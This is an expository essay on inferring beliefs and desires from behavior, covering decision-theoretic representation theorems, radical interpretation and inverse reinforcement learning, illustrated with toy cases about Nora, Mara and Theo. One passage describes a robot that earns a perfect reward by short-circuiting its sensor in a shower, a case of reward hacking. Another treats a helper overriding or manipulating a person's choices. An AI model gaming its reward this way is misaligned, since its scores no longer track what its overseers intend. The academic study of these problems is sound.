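With *c* = ½, *A* goes from probability 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and from desirability 1 to 1/1.5 = ⅔, while not-*A* goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and from −1 to −2. The recipe works because each proposition's probability multiplied by its desirability stays the same, so the averages still come out right, and because a higher *D* always gives a higher *D*′, so her preferences keep their order. The new probabilities still add up to 1, since the logical truth has desirability 0. (Machine learning researchers know a related way of changing an agent's scores without changing its best policy, called reward shaping.)

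When there are three possibilities, the two accounts can disagree about which is most likely. Suppose Nora has applied for a job, and let *c* = ½ again.

| What Nora may hear | Probability (gloomy reading) | Desirability (gloomy reading) | Probability (hopeful reading) | Desirability (hopeful reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the job | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| The firm postpones its decision | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
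| The firm turns her down | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −1.33 |

On the gloomy reading, Nora expects the firm to turn her down and wouldn't mind very much. On the hopeful reading, she thinks she will probably do better than that, and a refusal would hurt more. Both readings give her the same preferences among these possibilities and their combinations. But a friend wondering whether to prepare her for bad news would want to know which one was right.

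This freedom is limited because the factor 1 + *c*·*D*(*X*) has to be positive for every proposition, or some probabilities would be zero or negative. If things could be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad for Nora, only *c* = 0 would work and her preferences would fix her probabilities. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, doubt that people's preferences are unbounded, and see no reason why a person would need unbounded preferences to have beliefs.

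### Adding meaning

Davidson took up Jeffrey's theory in a 1980 paper, "Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action". He thought a radical interpreter couldn't use Ramsey's method, because to offer Lisbon to Nora if a coin lands heads, the observer has to explain the gamble to her, and she has to understand it as he does. Jeffrey needed only preferences between propositions, and Davidson replaced the propositions with sentences that the interpreter doesn't yet understand. The interpreter's evidence is which of two sentences the speaker would prefer to be true.

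The interpreter still needs to know which sentences are negations or combinations of others, because Jeffrey's calculations depend on it. Davidson found a way to get this from the speaker's preferences. A sentence and its negation can't both be better than a logical truth, since the logical truth's desirability is a weighted average of theirs. So the interpreter looks for an expression that joins two sentences into one and tests whether the speaker's preferences follow this pattern when the interpreter reads the expression as "not both". Davidson showed that, if the pattern holds throughout and the speaker isn't indifferent to everything, the expression can have no other truth-functional reading. The interpreter can then define "not *s*" as "not both *s* and *s*", and build "and", "or" and the other truth-functional connectives in similar ways.

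He can then use Jeffrey's method to work out how probable and how desirable the speaker considers each sentence. Finally, he looks at what raises and lowers these probabilities and interprets the sentences using charity, as he did with the sentence about rain.

Davidson knew that Jeffrey's method does not fully determine the probabilities and desirabilities, and he welcomed this as the same sort of indeterminacy he already accepted for meaning. The comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius seems much less apt here, because the two scales describe the same temperature, while the gloomy and hopeful readings differ about what Nora expects to happen. Davidson also admitted that the formal theory has no room for irrationality, and that an interpreter of real people has to compensate with a great deal of charity.

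### Is she really like that?

So far the rival accounts have all assumed that Nora's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and that she maximizes expected utility. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that without this assumption, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break those laws. Suppose that her degree of belief in anything is the square of the probability that Savage would assign to her, and that when she chooses, she weights each outcome by the square root of her belief. She then believes to degree ¼ that the coin will land heads and to degree ¼ that it will land tails, a total of ½. But the square root undoes the square, so she makes exactly the choices of someone who believes each to degree ½ and maximizes expected utility. Ramsey would have got ½ because he assumed that the two beliefs add up to 1.

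The squares may be just another scale for the same state of mind, since squaring keeps the order of Nora's confidence. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* accepts that several such representations determine the same preferences, but denies that all of them are psychologically equivalent. That seems right, because if Nora thinks that rain has probability ⅓, she is more confident that it will stay dry than that it will rain, whereas if she thinks that it has probability ½, she is equally confident of both.

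Meacham and Weisberg go further and deny that we can learn anything about what a person believes and wants from a theorem of this kind alone. A cash machine behaves as if it were a tireless bank clerk, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who has been maximizing expected utility, suffers a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, and so his behavior, unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, anyone who applies the theorem will wrongly assign him the same beliefs and desires as before.

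Meacham and Weisberg reply that anyone who denies that such a Holmes is possible has added an assumption linking preferences to states of mind. If the assumption is a claim about actual people, the evidence is against it. People leave the room to avoid touching a cockroach they know is harmless, and they give in to temptations they know are bad for them. If the assumption is only a definition, Meacham and Weisberg find the result uninteresting, presumably because we wanted to know about the beliefs and desires that explain what people do, not about numbers defined from their choices.

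Under reading A, Mara's case is a milder version of Holmes's. An analyst who applies the theorem to her choices has ruled out this reading before examining her case.

### Television when tired

Arriving at reading B is also difficult. If Mara's two options are described only as "exercise" and "television", she prefers one on some evenings and the other on the rest, which violates Savage's condition that preferences between consequences not depend on the state. The natural remedy is to treat television when tired and television when rested as different outcomes, and to say that she has a consistent preference about each.

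John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) shows how distinguishing options more finely can remove an apparent inconsistency in someone's preferences. His character Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But when he is offered a choice between mountaineering and staying home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences form a circle, which seems irrational. Maurice answers that staying home would be cowardly if he turned down mountaineering to do it, but not if he turned down Rome. If we treat these as two different options, his preferences no longer form a circle.

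We could describe anyone's outcomes this way, partly by what the person turned down to get them. No outcome would then appear in two different choices, so no set of choices between pairs of options could form a circle, and the requirement to be consistent would exclude nothing. Nor can we test whether Maurice cares about the difference between staying at home after turning down only Rome and staying at home after turning down only the mountains by offering him a choice between the two, because they can't both be options in the same choice.

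Broome concluded that we need a rule about which differences may count, and proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but the day of the week on which Maurice received the invitation would not be. Counting whatever differences Maurice cares about would be circular, because what he cares about is what the observer is trying to find out. Broome's rule avoids this circularity by relying on a view about what it is reasonable to care about, which doesn't come from Maurice's choices. Applying the rule to Mara requires a view on whether being tired is a good reason to want television.

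### A trilemma for interpreters

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider a radical interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person and wants to work out what she believes, desires and means. They assume there is a right answer, and argue that an interpreter who relies on the existing representation theorems will fail to find it for at least one of three reasons.

If the interpreter places only weak conditions on the person's preferences, as Jeffrey did, he gets several incompatible sets of beliefs. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of someone who considers two propositions, that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London, and that she will have a successful career and it will snow in Copenhagen. They say her preferences leave open which she thinks more likely. As stated, the example doesn't work, because if she doesn't care where it snows, the two propositions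 are equally desirable. Jeffrey's recipe then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and the likelier one stays likelier. But in the example of Nora's job application, the propositions differ in desirability, and the order of their probabilities does change.

The problem also affects Davidson's plan for meaning. Suppose one acceptable account gives a speaker probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two sentences, and another reverses them. If holding a sentence true means believing it to a degree above about 0.5, she holds a different sentence true on each account. The interpreter applies charity to the sentences she holds true, so the two accounts may lead him to different translations.

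The interpreter can get unique probabilities by placing stronger conditions on a person's preferences, as Savage did, but hardly anyone meets those conditions. They require preferences about acts that have the same consequence whatever happens. For instance, some act would have to turn out just as well if a meteorite wiped out humanity as if humanity survived for another 200,000 years. If having beliefs meant meeting Savage's conditions, a person without preferences about such impossible acts would have no beliefs.

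The interpreter can instead add information that choices don't reveal. The philosopher James Joyce added facts about which of two propositions a person is more confident of, and these, together with Jeffrey's conditions, single out one set of probabilities. But those facts are part of what the interpreter wanted to discover. Bradley added preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". We can offer someone a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but it is hard to see what choice would reveal a preference between the two conditionals.

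Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think a future theory is unlikely to do better, because its conditions would have to be weak enough for everyone with beliefs to meet them and strong enough to leave only one interpretation. They don't claim to have shown that none could.

They direct the argument at David Lewis as well as Davidson. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, replies that Lewis never relied on a representation theorem. Elliott distinguishes preferences that agree with a decision theory from preferences that also satisfy the stronger conditions a theorist adds to prove uniqueness. Even if Lewis had thought that people were perfectly rational, he would have had no reason to expect them to meet the stronger conditions. Elliott thinks the theorems show that preferences don't in general determine beliefs and desires, which is the opposite of what many people take from them.

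He also rejects the step from choices to preferences. Imagine a cyclist who sees another coming toward him in his lane. He would rather change lanes than carry on and let the other rider go around him, and would rather carry on than stop. But if he discovers that he can't change lanes, he may suspect that the other rider can't either, and stop instead of carrying on. Taking away an option can change what a person believes, so what he would choose from a shorter list doesn't always show what he preferred when the list was longer.

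On Elliott's account, Lewis's interpreter considers how a person would act after any of the experiences she might have had, and assumes that she forms fairly reasonable beliefs in response to them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson had objected that the interpreter can't use this assumption without first knowing her evidence and her prior beliefs. Elliott answers that the interpreter can work out all of these together, constrained by her sensory input and her behavior. This seems a good defense of Lewis, but it relies heavily on the assumption that her beliefs are fairly reasonable. It also doesn't help Davidson, who did want to derive probabilities from preferences by Jeffrey's method.

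## What can be recovered if the agent is assumed to be rational?

The representation theorems concern preferences among options that a person considers all at once. Most of what people do comes in sequences, where one choice changes the situation in which the next is made. Mara may watch television on a tired evening because she enjoys it more than running, or because resting will let her run well tomorrow. She is perfectly rational under either explanation, but her preferences are different.

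*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the main method in computer science for inferring what an agent wants from behavior of this kind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function and learns by trial and error which policy earns the most reward. In IRL, the observer starts with the policy π, or a record of behavior that reveals it, assumes a planner *p*, and solves *p*(*R*) = π for the reward function *R*.

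Economists do nearly the same thing under the name *dynamic discrete choice*, often to predict behavior in conditions nobody has seen. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been so high, and has varied so little, that past data cannot show what a lower tax would do. Researchers inferred car owners' preferences from what they bought and sold under the high tax, then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on gas would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

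### The reward that explains everything

A standard IRL problem has a list of *states* that the agent can be in, a list of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another, called the *dynamics* of the environment. A *discount rate* β sets how much later rewards count. With β = 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts for 0.9 times as much as the same reward today, and a reward the day after for 0.81 times as much. A rational agent picks the policy with the highest discounted total reward.

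A reward function that gives zero to every action in every state makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used the term *degeneracy* for the problem that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Excluding the zero function doesn't solve it, because a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else also fits perfectly, though it only restates the behavior as a preference. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, but they offered this rule as a heuristic, and the behavior provides no evidence for it.

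Many later researchers replaced the perfect planner with a slightly noisy one. This agent follows the *softmax* rule, choosing each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of that action's total. If the totals of two actions differ by 1, the agent takes the better one about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95% of the time. An agent whose reward was always zero would choose at random, so any other pattern rules out that reward. The frequencies also show how strongly the agent prefers one action to another, whereas a perfect planner would take the better action every time, whether the gap was 1 or 3. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) similarly proved that when people compare two sequences of events, noisy comparisons of this form narrow down the reward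 more than flawless ones.

Economists usually explain the noise by assuming that the agent always makes the best choice but has passing reasons that the observer can't see, while computer scientists usually assume that the agent values some unpredictability in its own behavior. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, with suitable scaling, the two assumptions predict exactly the same behavior. So no record of choices could show which is right, even though both fields take the planner as known.

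### Two banks of a river

The softmax planner still leaves a family of reward functions that fit equally well. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a *potential*, to each state, and change the reward as follows:

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − βE[Φ(*s*′)].

Here *s* is the agent's current state, *a* is its action, and E[Φ(*s*′)] is the average potential of its next state. This change is called *potential shaping*, and it does not affect what a rational agent does.

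Theo lives by a river. Each day he either stays on his current bank, left (L) or right (R), or takes the ferry to the other. He enjoys the ride from left to right, which has a reward of 5, and everything else has a reward of 0. Let β = 0.9, Φ(L) = 0 and Φ(R) = 10.

| What Theo does | Original score | Change from shaping | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the left | 0 | 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
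| Crosses from left to right | 5 | 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9 | −4 |
| Crosses from right to left | 0 | 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 10 |
| Stays on the right | 0 | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 | 1 |

On the new scores, Theo dislikes the outward ride and loves the ride home, but the changes cancel out over any path he takes. If he starts on the left, crosses and comes straight back, they add −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. If he crosses and stays on the right for good, they add −9 at first and then 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the sum is again 0. Every path that starts on the right gains 10. In general, every path gains the potential of its starting state, because the amount that shaping subtracts on one day is added back, after discounting, on the next. All of Theo's options on a given day start from the same bank, so their values shift by the same amount, and their order and the gaps between them stay the same. Under both reward functions,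 he crosses every day if he is a perfect chooser, and has the same odds of crossing if he is a noisy one.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Economists had been studying the same ambiguity. Kang cites work by Rust in 1994 and credits the central result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that two reward functions that yield the same choices in their model can differ only by shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the corresponding result for the softmax planner. For a given policy, dynamics and discount rate, each potential determines exactly one reward function.

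Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *n* × *k* scores to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy gives only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one free number per state, or two in total for Theo.

### Does it matter which one is right?

The ambiguity often doesn't matter for recommending better behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that all the candidate reward functions agree about how much better one policy is than another, as long as the dynamics and the discount rate stay the same. Any of them can therefore be used to recommend a better policy. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travelers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to recommend better routes. Recommending routes on roads that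 people already drive doesn't require knowing which of the equivalent reward functions is really theirs.

The difference shows when circumstances change. If the right-hand pier closes and the ferry brings its passengers back to the left bank, boarding still scores 5 in the first table and −4 in the second. Theo should therefore keep boarding according to the first table and stay at home according to the second.

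Skalse and colleagues proved that even less can be recovered when rewards depend on where an action leads. An observer can then learn only an action's average reward over its possible outcomes. If the ferry lands at a café half the time and at a marsh the other half, Theo's choices can't show whether he likes both a little or loves the café and hates the marsh. If the ferry started landing only at the marsh, his past choices wouldn't show how much he would want to board. When the dynamics change in enough states, the learned reward may be almost unconstrained in the new environment.

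Economists usually remove the remaining freedom by fixing the score of one action in each state, which they call an *anchor*. In Rust's model of when a bus company replaces its engines, the cost of a new engine is part of the model, and the rest is estimated from data. For Theo, we might assume that staying scores 0 on either bank. Shaping changes the score for staying by 0.1 × Φ, so both potentials must be 0, and only the first table fits this assumption.

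Kang calls the anchor a normalization and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behavior the model can fit. That is true in the original environment, but once the pier closes, what the model implies Theo should do depends on the anchor. The assumption that staying put is worth the same to him on both banks becomes a substantive claim about him.

Restricting what the agent can care about also helps identify his preferences. If Theo cares only about which bank he is on, staying on the left bank and crossing from it must score the same, and the potentials above would change those two scores by 0 and −9. The two banks must therefore have equal potentials, which only add the same constant to every score and so affect no decision. But this restriction rules out the possibility that he enjoys the ferry ride itself.

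### Watching the same agent in different circumstances

More varied data is a better remedy. Cao and colleagues proved that when agents share a reward function but face different dynamics or have different discount rates, their policies usually determine that function, except for a constant added to every reward.

Theo's case shows why. Imagine that we watch him once when β = 0.9 and once when he is much less patient and β = 0.3. A wrong reward function that fits both records must differ from the right one by shaping with some potential Φ at the first rate and by shaping with some potential Ψ at the second, and the two changes must be identical. For staying put, that means 0.1 × Φ = 0.7 × Ψ on each bank, so Φ = 7Ψ. For crossing from the left, it means

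Φ(L) − 0.9Φ(R) = Ψ(L) − 0.3Ψ(R).

Substituting 7Ψ for Φ gives 6Ψ(L) = 6Ψ(R), so the potentials are equal on both banks and only a constant is left. The second table fails this test, and we could observe the failure, because with β = 0.3 crossing and coming back would be worth −4 + 0.3 × 10 = −1, and Theo would stay on the left.

The general condition is that the two environments are what Cao and colleagues call *value-distinguishing*, meaning that only a constant change to the reward counts as shaping in both. The condition fails if the agent's actions don't affect where it ends up. If a coin decided each night which bank Theo slept on, shaping would raise or lower all his options on a bank equally, whatever his discount rate. Even when the condition holds, two nearly identical environments may give poor estimates, because small errors in the observed policies cause large errors in the reward.

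The observer also has to know both discount rates and both sets of dynamics, and the agent has to want the same things in both environments. If no reward function fits both records, at least one of these assumptions is false, so a second environment can let the observer detect a mistake that would go unnoticed with only one. But finding a reward function that fits both doesn't prove that the agent's wants stayed the same. For people, the assumption that wants stay the same is often doubtful, since what someone wants when hurried or tired may itself be in dispute.

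Sometimes the observer can choose the circumstances in which the agent acts. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers rangers who want to anticipate poachers. If the rangers always divide their time between sites in the same way, they learn only the average appeal of each site to a poacher. Suppose they guard each of two sites half the time, and one is worth 4 to him when unguarded and −2 when guarded, while the other is worth 1 either way. Both average 1, so he visits them equally often, but permanent guards would deter him only at the first. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no amount of data from one fixed patrol is enough to choose a good strategy. They propose varying the patrols to learn most about the preferences that matter for the rangers' decisions.

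### What the agent expects to happen

So far the observer has known what the agent believes. Cao and colleagues estimate the dynamics from behavior and assume that the agent optimizes against those same dynamics, so in effect they assume that its beliefs about them are true. Rawat and Rust likewise describe both fields as inferring preferences from people who maximize reward given their beliefs. The tennis study instead assumed desires and inferred beliefs. An observer who knows neither the agent's beliefs nor its desires is in the same position as with Nora's rain tickets.

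*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much behavior reveals about beliefs under very favorable assumptions. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximize and how often it occurs, and the agent is optimal. The agent is also *grounded*, meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer knows nothing else about the agent's *world model*, the set of cause-and-effect relations that guides its decisions.

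Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Two patients in five have good blood pressure. Treatment 0 works for one of those two and treatment 1 works for both, while each treatment works for one of the other three. The AI knows all this and prefers treatment 1. The question is which treatment it would choose if a second drug gave everybody good blood pressure.

Nobody has seen how the three patients with poor blood pressure would respond to treatment once the drug had improved it. Treatment 1 might work for all of them or none, so its overall success rate could be anything from 40% to 100%. The range for treatment 0 is 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct one world model in which treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 only 20%, and another in which treatment 0 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 1 only 40%. Both predict exactly what the observer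 has seen, so he can't tell which treatment the AI would choose.

They prove that an observer can rule out a decision in a new setting of this sort only when some alternative is better on every world model that fits the data. That is more likely if the new setting resembles common cases in the old one. If nine patients in ten already had good blood pressure, the unseen cases could shift each success rate by at most ten percentage points. They also prove that behavior alone can't show whether an AI system considers its own decisions fair or harmful, because those judgments depend on what it thinks would have happened otherwise, which its choices don't reveal.

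### A slightly wrong planner

All of these results assume that the observer has the right planner, but nobody has an exact planner for humans. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows how wrong the assumed planner can be before the observer infers a reward function that leads to the wrong policies.

They found that if an observer assumes a perfect planner, no error in that assumption is safe. Of the assumptions they studied, the one that leaves the most room for error is that the planner is *Boltzmann-rational*. Such a planner is noisy. It applies the softmax rule but evaluates the future as if every later choice would be perfect. An observer who assumes this will still learn which policies are best for the agent, provided that the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. This condition covers a wide range of imperfect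 people, but not Mara as reading A describes her, because on tired evenings she never does what is best for her. If the observer wants to learn the whole ranking of policies, he can be wrong only about the amount of noise.

With any of the standard planners, an observer who assumes the wrong discount rate may infer the wrong preferences. Suppose Theo's real rate is 0.3 and the first table is correct, so he should cross. An observer who assumes β = 0.9 may settle on the second table, and an adviser who combined that table with Theo's real rate would tell him to stay at home. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. The same problem arises if the observer is wrong about the dynamics.

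Skalse and Abate had asked only whether the inferred reward gives exactly the right policies, and expected that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to nearly correct ones. To study errors of different sizes, they needed to measure how far apart two reward functions are. The difference between their scores is a poor measure, because doubling every score doesn't change the agent's choices, and two sets of tiny scores can be numerically close but lead to opposite policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they therefore used a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. They concluded that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

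*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for one kind of error. If an expert's behavior is what some slightly different reward function would have produced, the inferred reward works about as well in new environments as the expert does, given enough data. A mistake about the amount of noise is of this kind, and the loss it causes grows with the square of the mistake. This is consistent with the 2024 result because it covers only experts whose behavior is close to what the assumed planner would do with the true reward. A systematic bias may take a person well outside that range.

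An observer can't easily detect such a bias from how well the model fits, because for any policy that takes every action at least occasionally, some reward function makes the softmax planner reproduce it exactly. The simplest sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, so the more often the agent takes an action, the more it is assumed to like it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that when the assumed planner is wrong, the method still returns a definite reward function, which need not be the agent's own.

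Still, fixing the planner helps a great deal. If the flatmate assumes that Mara is rational, every remaining reward function makes television the best choice on tired evenings, counting its effects on later days. These functions differ on whether she enjoys the television or is resting for tomorrow's run, but as long as her circumstances stay the same, he can leave the sofa free whichever is correct. Assuming a rational planner ruled out reading A from the start, as the representation theorems did. If he also had to infer her planner, no result proved here would limit what she might want.

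## What does behavior reveal if the agent may be irrational?

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes a planner and solves for the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can learn when he has to infer both. They made his task as easy as they could in every other respect by assuming that he knows the environment and the agent's whole policy.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano called much the same task the "easy goal inference problem". The observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano thought that even this problem was far from solved. Accurate prediction isn't enough, because a helper who predicts Mara perfectly has learned only how to do what she would have done. To do better on her behalf, he has to know which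 of her choices are mistakes, which the lookup table doesn't show.

### Any reward fits any policy

The first part of the paper's Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the *indifferent planner*. Suppose someone claims that Mara hates exercise. Her policy is compatible with the claim, since she may have an indifferent planner that makes her exercise when she is rested and watch television when she is tired, regardless of what she wants.

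The second part is that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. This is true by definition, but it means an observer can learn little about the planner from the policy. From Mara's evenings, he can rule out only planners that could never have produced them, such as one that returns television every evening whatever the scores.

The observer still couldn't identify the reward function if we excluded planners that ignore rewards, on the grounds that they aren't really planners. For any *R*, we can define a planner that chooses perfectly for every reward function except *R*, and returns π for *R*. It responds to rewards almost everywhere and, paired with *R*, it still produces π. The observer needs some reason other than the policy to think that people aren't like this.

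Theo's case was less serious because watching him at a second discount rate removed the ambiguity. Watching Mara in more circumstances wouldn't help, because her policy already covers every circumstance and the indifferent planner ignores rewards in all of them.

An observer who reasons in probabilities has the same difficulty. He wants to know how probable Mara's policy would be if her reward function were *R*, which is

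P(π | *R*) = Σ P(π | *R*, *p*) P(*p*),

where the sum runs over all planners. A planner is a function, so P(π | *R*, *p*) is 1 if *p*(*R*) = π and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the total prior probability of the planners that turn *R* into π, and he can't calculate it until he has decided how probable each planner is.

Treating all planners as equally probable doesn't help. Mara has two options on each of two kinds of evening, so there are four possible policies. Given any finite list of reward functions, a planner is any way of assigning one of the four policies to each function on the list. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners assign it Mara's policy. Her behavior is therefore equally probable under every reward function, and observing it doesn't change his opinion about what she wants.

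### Five accounts of Mara

Readings A and B are only two of the accounts that fit Mara's evenings. We can make two more by reversing signs. The negative of a reward function multiplies every score by −1. The negative of a planner, written −*p*, treats every reward function as if it were its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If a pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy, then so is (−*p*, −*R*), because the two reversals cancel:

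−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

A fifth account combines the indifferent planner with an empty reward function, which assigns 0 to everything. The table lists the score for exercise first, then the score for television.

| Reading | Scores | How the planner chooses | Advice when rested | Advice when tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 every evening | Highest score when rested; television when tired, whatever the scores | Exercise | Exercise |
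| B | 1 and 0 when rested, 0 and 1 when tired | Highest score | Exercise | Television |
| Negative of B | −1 and 0 when rested, 0 and −1 when tired | Lowest score | Television | Exercise |
| Negative of A | −1 and 0 every evening | Lowest score when rested; television when tired, whatever the scores | Television | Television |
| Empty | 0 and 0 every evening | Exercise when rested and television when tired, whatever the scores | None | None |

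The advice in each row is the option with the higher score. All five readings predict her evenings perfectly. There are only four ways to advise her for the two kinds of evening, and each of the first four readings leads to a different one.

The readings also differ on how well her life is going. On A, she fails to do what she wants on her tired evenings. On the negative of A, she fails on her rested evenings, when she goes for a run that she hates. On B she never fails, and on the negative of B she does the opposite of what she wants every evening. On the empty reading she wants nothing, so she cannot fail.

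Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner in B *greedy* because it always takes the action with the highest immediate score. Its reward function only restates Mara's behavior as a preference. We could construct such a pair for any agent, so B is degenerate, even though it is a sensible account of Mara. It seems sensible because, in this example, her choice on one evening doesn't affect the others. If she were resting in order to run well the next day, the greedy pair would leave that out and represent her as simply liking television when she is tired.

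A degenerate pair can therefore be correct, or close to it. But the recipe would work equally well on a gambler who is still betting after losing his house, and it would imply that this is what he wants.

### Could a cleverer experiment separate them?

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) explains why experiments, the usual way to settle such questions, don't work here unless the experimenter adds his own assumptions. In its example, a man bids for chocolate in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best to bid what the chocolate is worth to him. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions a random number and describes milk chocolate as sweet and dark chocolate as sour.

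Suppose a man hears a number and then bids on chocolate. He bids $5 for milk and $3 for dark, adding a dollar if the number was high and subtracting one if it was low. The obvious explanation is that he prefers milk chocolate and suffers from *anchoring bias*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates toward it. But he may enjoy naming prices close to numbers he has just heard, in which case adjusting his bid is rational.

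He may even prefer dark chocolate, valuing it at $5 and milk at $3. The pleasant word "sweet" would then have to add $2 to his bid and the unpleasant word "sour" subtract $2. This effect, too, could be either a bias or a real difference in how much he enjoys the chocolate. That makes six planner-reward pairs, two for a man who prefers milk and four for a man who prefers dark.

We could let him choose the number that the auctioneer mentions. If he enjoys naming nearby prices, he should ask for a low number so that he can enjoy making a cheap bid. If he has a bias and knows it, he should ask for the number he would have bid anyway. If he does the latter, someone who insists that he is rational can add that he also enjoys choosing numbers close to his own valuation. Armstrong argues that this sounds contrived only because we already assume a great deal about people, for instance that they want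 money and are fairly good at getting it. He thinks these assumptions are true, but the observer has to bring them to the experiment.

### How bad can the advice be?

The *regret* of a policy, for a given reward function, is the most that any policy could earn minus what this policy earns. An adviser who doesn't know someone's reward function would like a policy with low regret whichever reward function is correct. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved a limit on how low that regret can be guaranteed to be.

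Everitt and colleagues studied agents that receive their rewards through a faulty channel, such as a house robot that gets a perfect score for standing in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. If the channel might distort rewards in any way at all, the robot can't tell whether its reward for showering or its reward for baking cakes is the false one. They showed that the worst-case regret of any policy is then at least half that of the worst policy available.

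To prove this, they paired each reward function *R*, whose scores lie between −1 and 1, with its reverse, −*R*. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals any policy can earn under *R*, and let *V* be the total the adviser's policy earns. Its regret under *R* is *M* − *V*. Under −*R* every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −*m*, the adviser's policy earns −*V*, and its regret is *V* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is at least half of *M* − *m*. If we choose the *R* for which *M* − *m* is largest, then *M* − *m* is the greatest regret any policy can have.

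On a single evening, bad advice can leave Mara worse off by at most 2, which happens if the option her flatmate recommends scores −1 and the other scores 1. This can happen whether he recommends exercise or television. If he tosses a coin, her average loss is at most 1, half as much, and according to the theorem no policy does better in the worst case.

The theorem isn't about behavior, and it applies equally to an adviser who has never met Mara. By Theorem 1, the flatmate is in the same position as that adviser, because even complete knowledge of Mara's policy doesn't rule out any reward function. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, saw little new in this step and urged them to emphasize their result about simplicity instead. The theorem that applies to the adviser is also only a worst-case result. If the flatmate has grounds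 for thinking that the negative of A is far-fetched, he can ignore the losses he would cause if it were true.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend choosing whatever does best under the least favorable reward function consistent with the evidence. This is sensible when the evidence has ruled out some reward functions. Mara's policy alone rules out none, and if the flatmate measured his performance by regret, this approach would have him toss the coin.

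He might also be able to change what Mara does. Armstrong's blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips it back. The agent may always want to press the first button and be forced to stop by the switch, or always want to press the second and be freed to do so by the switch. The switch may also change what the agent wants.

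The same question arises about people, because a person's policy includes what she would do if someone drugged or manipulated her. Armstrong and Mindermann say a helper *overrides* someone's reward function when he puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret. But on reading A, a flatmate who could hypnotize Mara into exercising on tired evenings would raise her total score. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

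### Adding a preference for simple explanations

Results like Theorem 1 are common and rarely trouble scientists. For example, every observation so far fits the hypothesis that gravity will reverse next Tuesday, but we reject it because a simpler hypothesis fits too. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is their argument that we can't dismiss the stranger accounts of Mara by appealing to simplicity in this way.

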